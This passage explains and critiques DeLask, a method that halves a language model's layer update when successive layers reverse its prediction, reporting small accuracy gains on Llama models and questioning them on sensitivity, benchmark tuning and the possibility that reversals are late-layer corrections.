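A drift of 1 means that two successive layers changed the prediction in the same direction, and −1 means that they changed it in exactly opposite directions. Suppose one layer raises the probability of "Canberra" from 30 to 50 per cent and lowers that of "Sydney" from 50 to 30, and the next layer moves them to 35 and 45. If no other word's probability changes, the drift at the later layer is −1.

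When the drift is below a threshold, set at −0.15 in the best runs, DeLask blends the layer's hidden state with the one before it:

new h(l) = a × h(l) + (1 − a) × h(l−1), where a = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × drift))

This is the same as keeping a fraction, a, of what the layer added. The formula is meant to remove more of the update when the reversal is stronger, but the best setting of β, 0.01, keeps a between 0.497 and 0.5 whenever the rule applies. So in practice, DeLask halves the update of any layer that reverses the prediction enough.

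The method uses layers 15 to 30 of a 32-layer model, so it covers only the upper part of CoCoA's range. Li and colleagues tested it on two Llama models. With LLaMA3-8B, accuracy rose from 39.72 to 41.74 per cent on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and from 71.61 to 72.65 per cent on TriviaQA. The gains on the other benchmarks were about one point or less. With LLaMA2-7B, most scores rose by similar amounts, but the MMLU score fell slightly.

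The method's sensitivity test casts doubt on gains of this size. Changing β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered TruthfulQA accuracy from 41.74 to 40.37 per cent, which removed about two thirds of the improvement. That change alters the fraction a by at most 0.00125, so it should have made almost no difference. Li and colleagues also chose the threshold using TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks on which they report results.

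DeLask assumes that the output step can decode the middle layers, although the logit lens sometimes decodes them incorrectly, and that a reversal is an error. Li and colleagues found support for the second assumption by removing one layer at a time from LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy tended to rise when the removed layer had negative drift, except for the last layer. An older study, *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (2024), similarly found that disabling attention in some early or late layers reduced hallucinations, but disabling it in layer 12 or 16 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat sharply lowered accuracy.

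But a reversal can also be a correction. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found answers that looked wrong partway through the network until late layers corrected them. Answers with a large dip along the way were three to seven times as likely to change when Deng compressed or removed parts of the late layers. If "Sydney" leads at layer 20 and layer 21 begins to restore "Canberra", DeLask may halve the update that was correcting the mistake.
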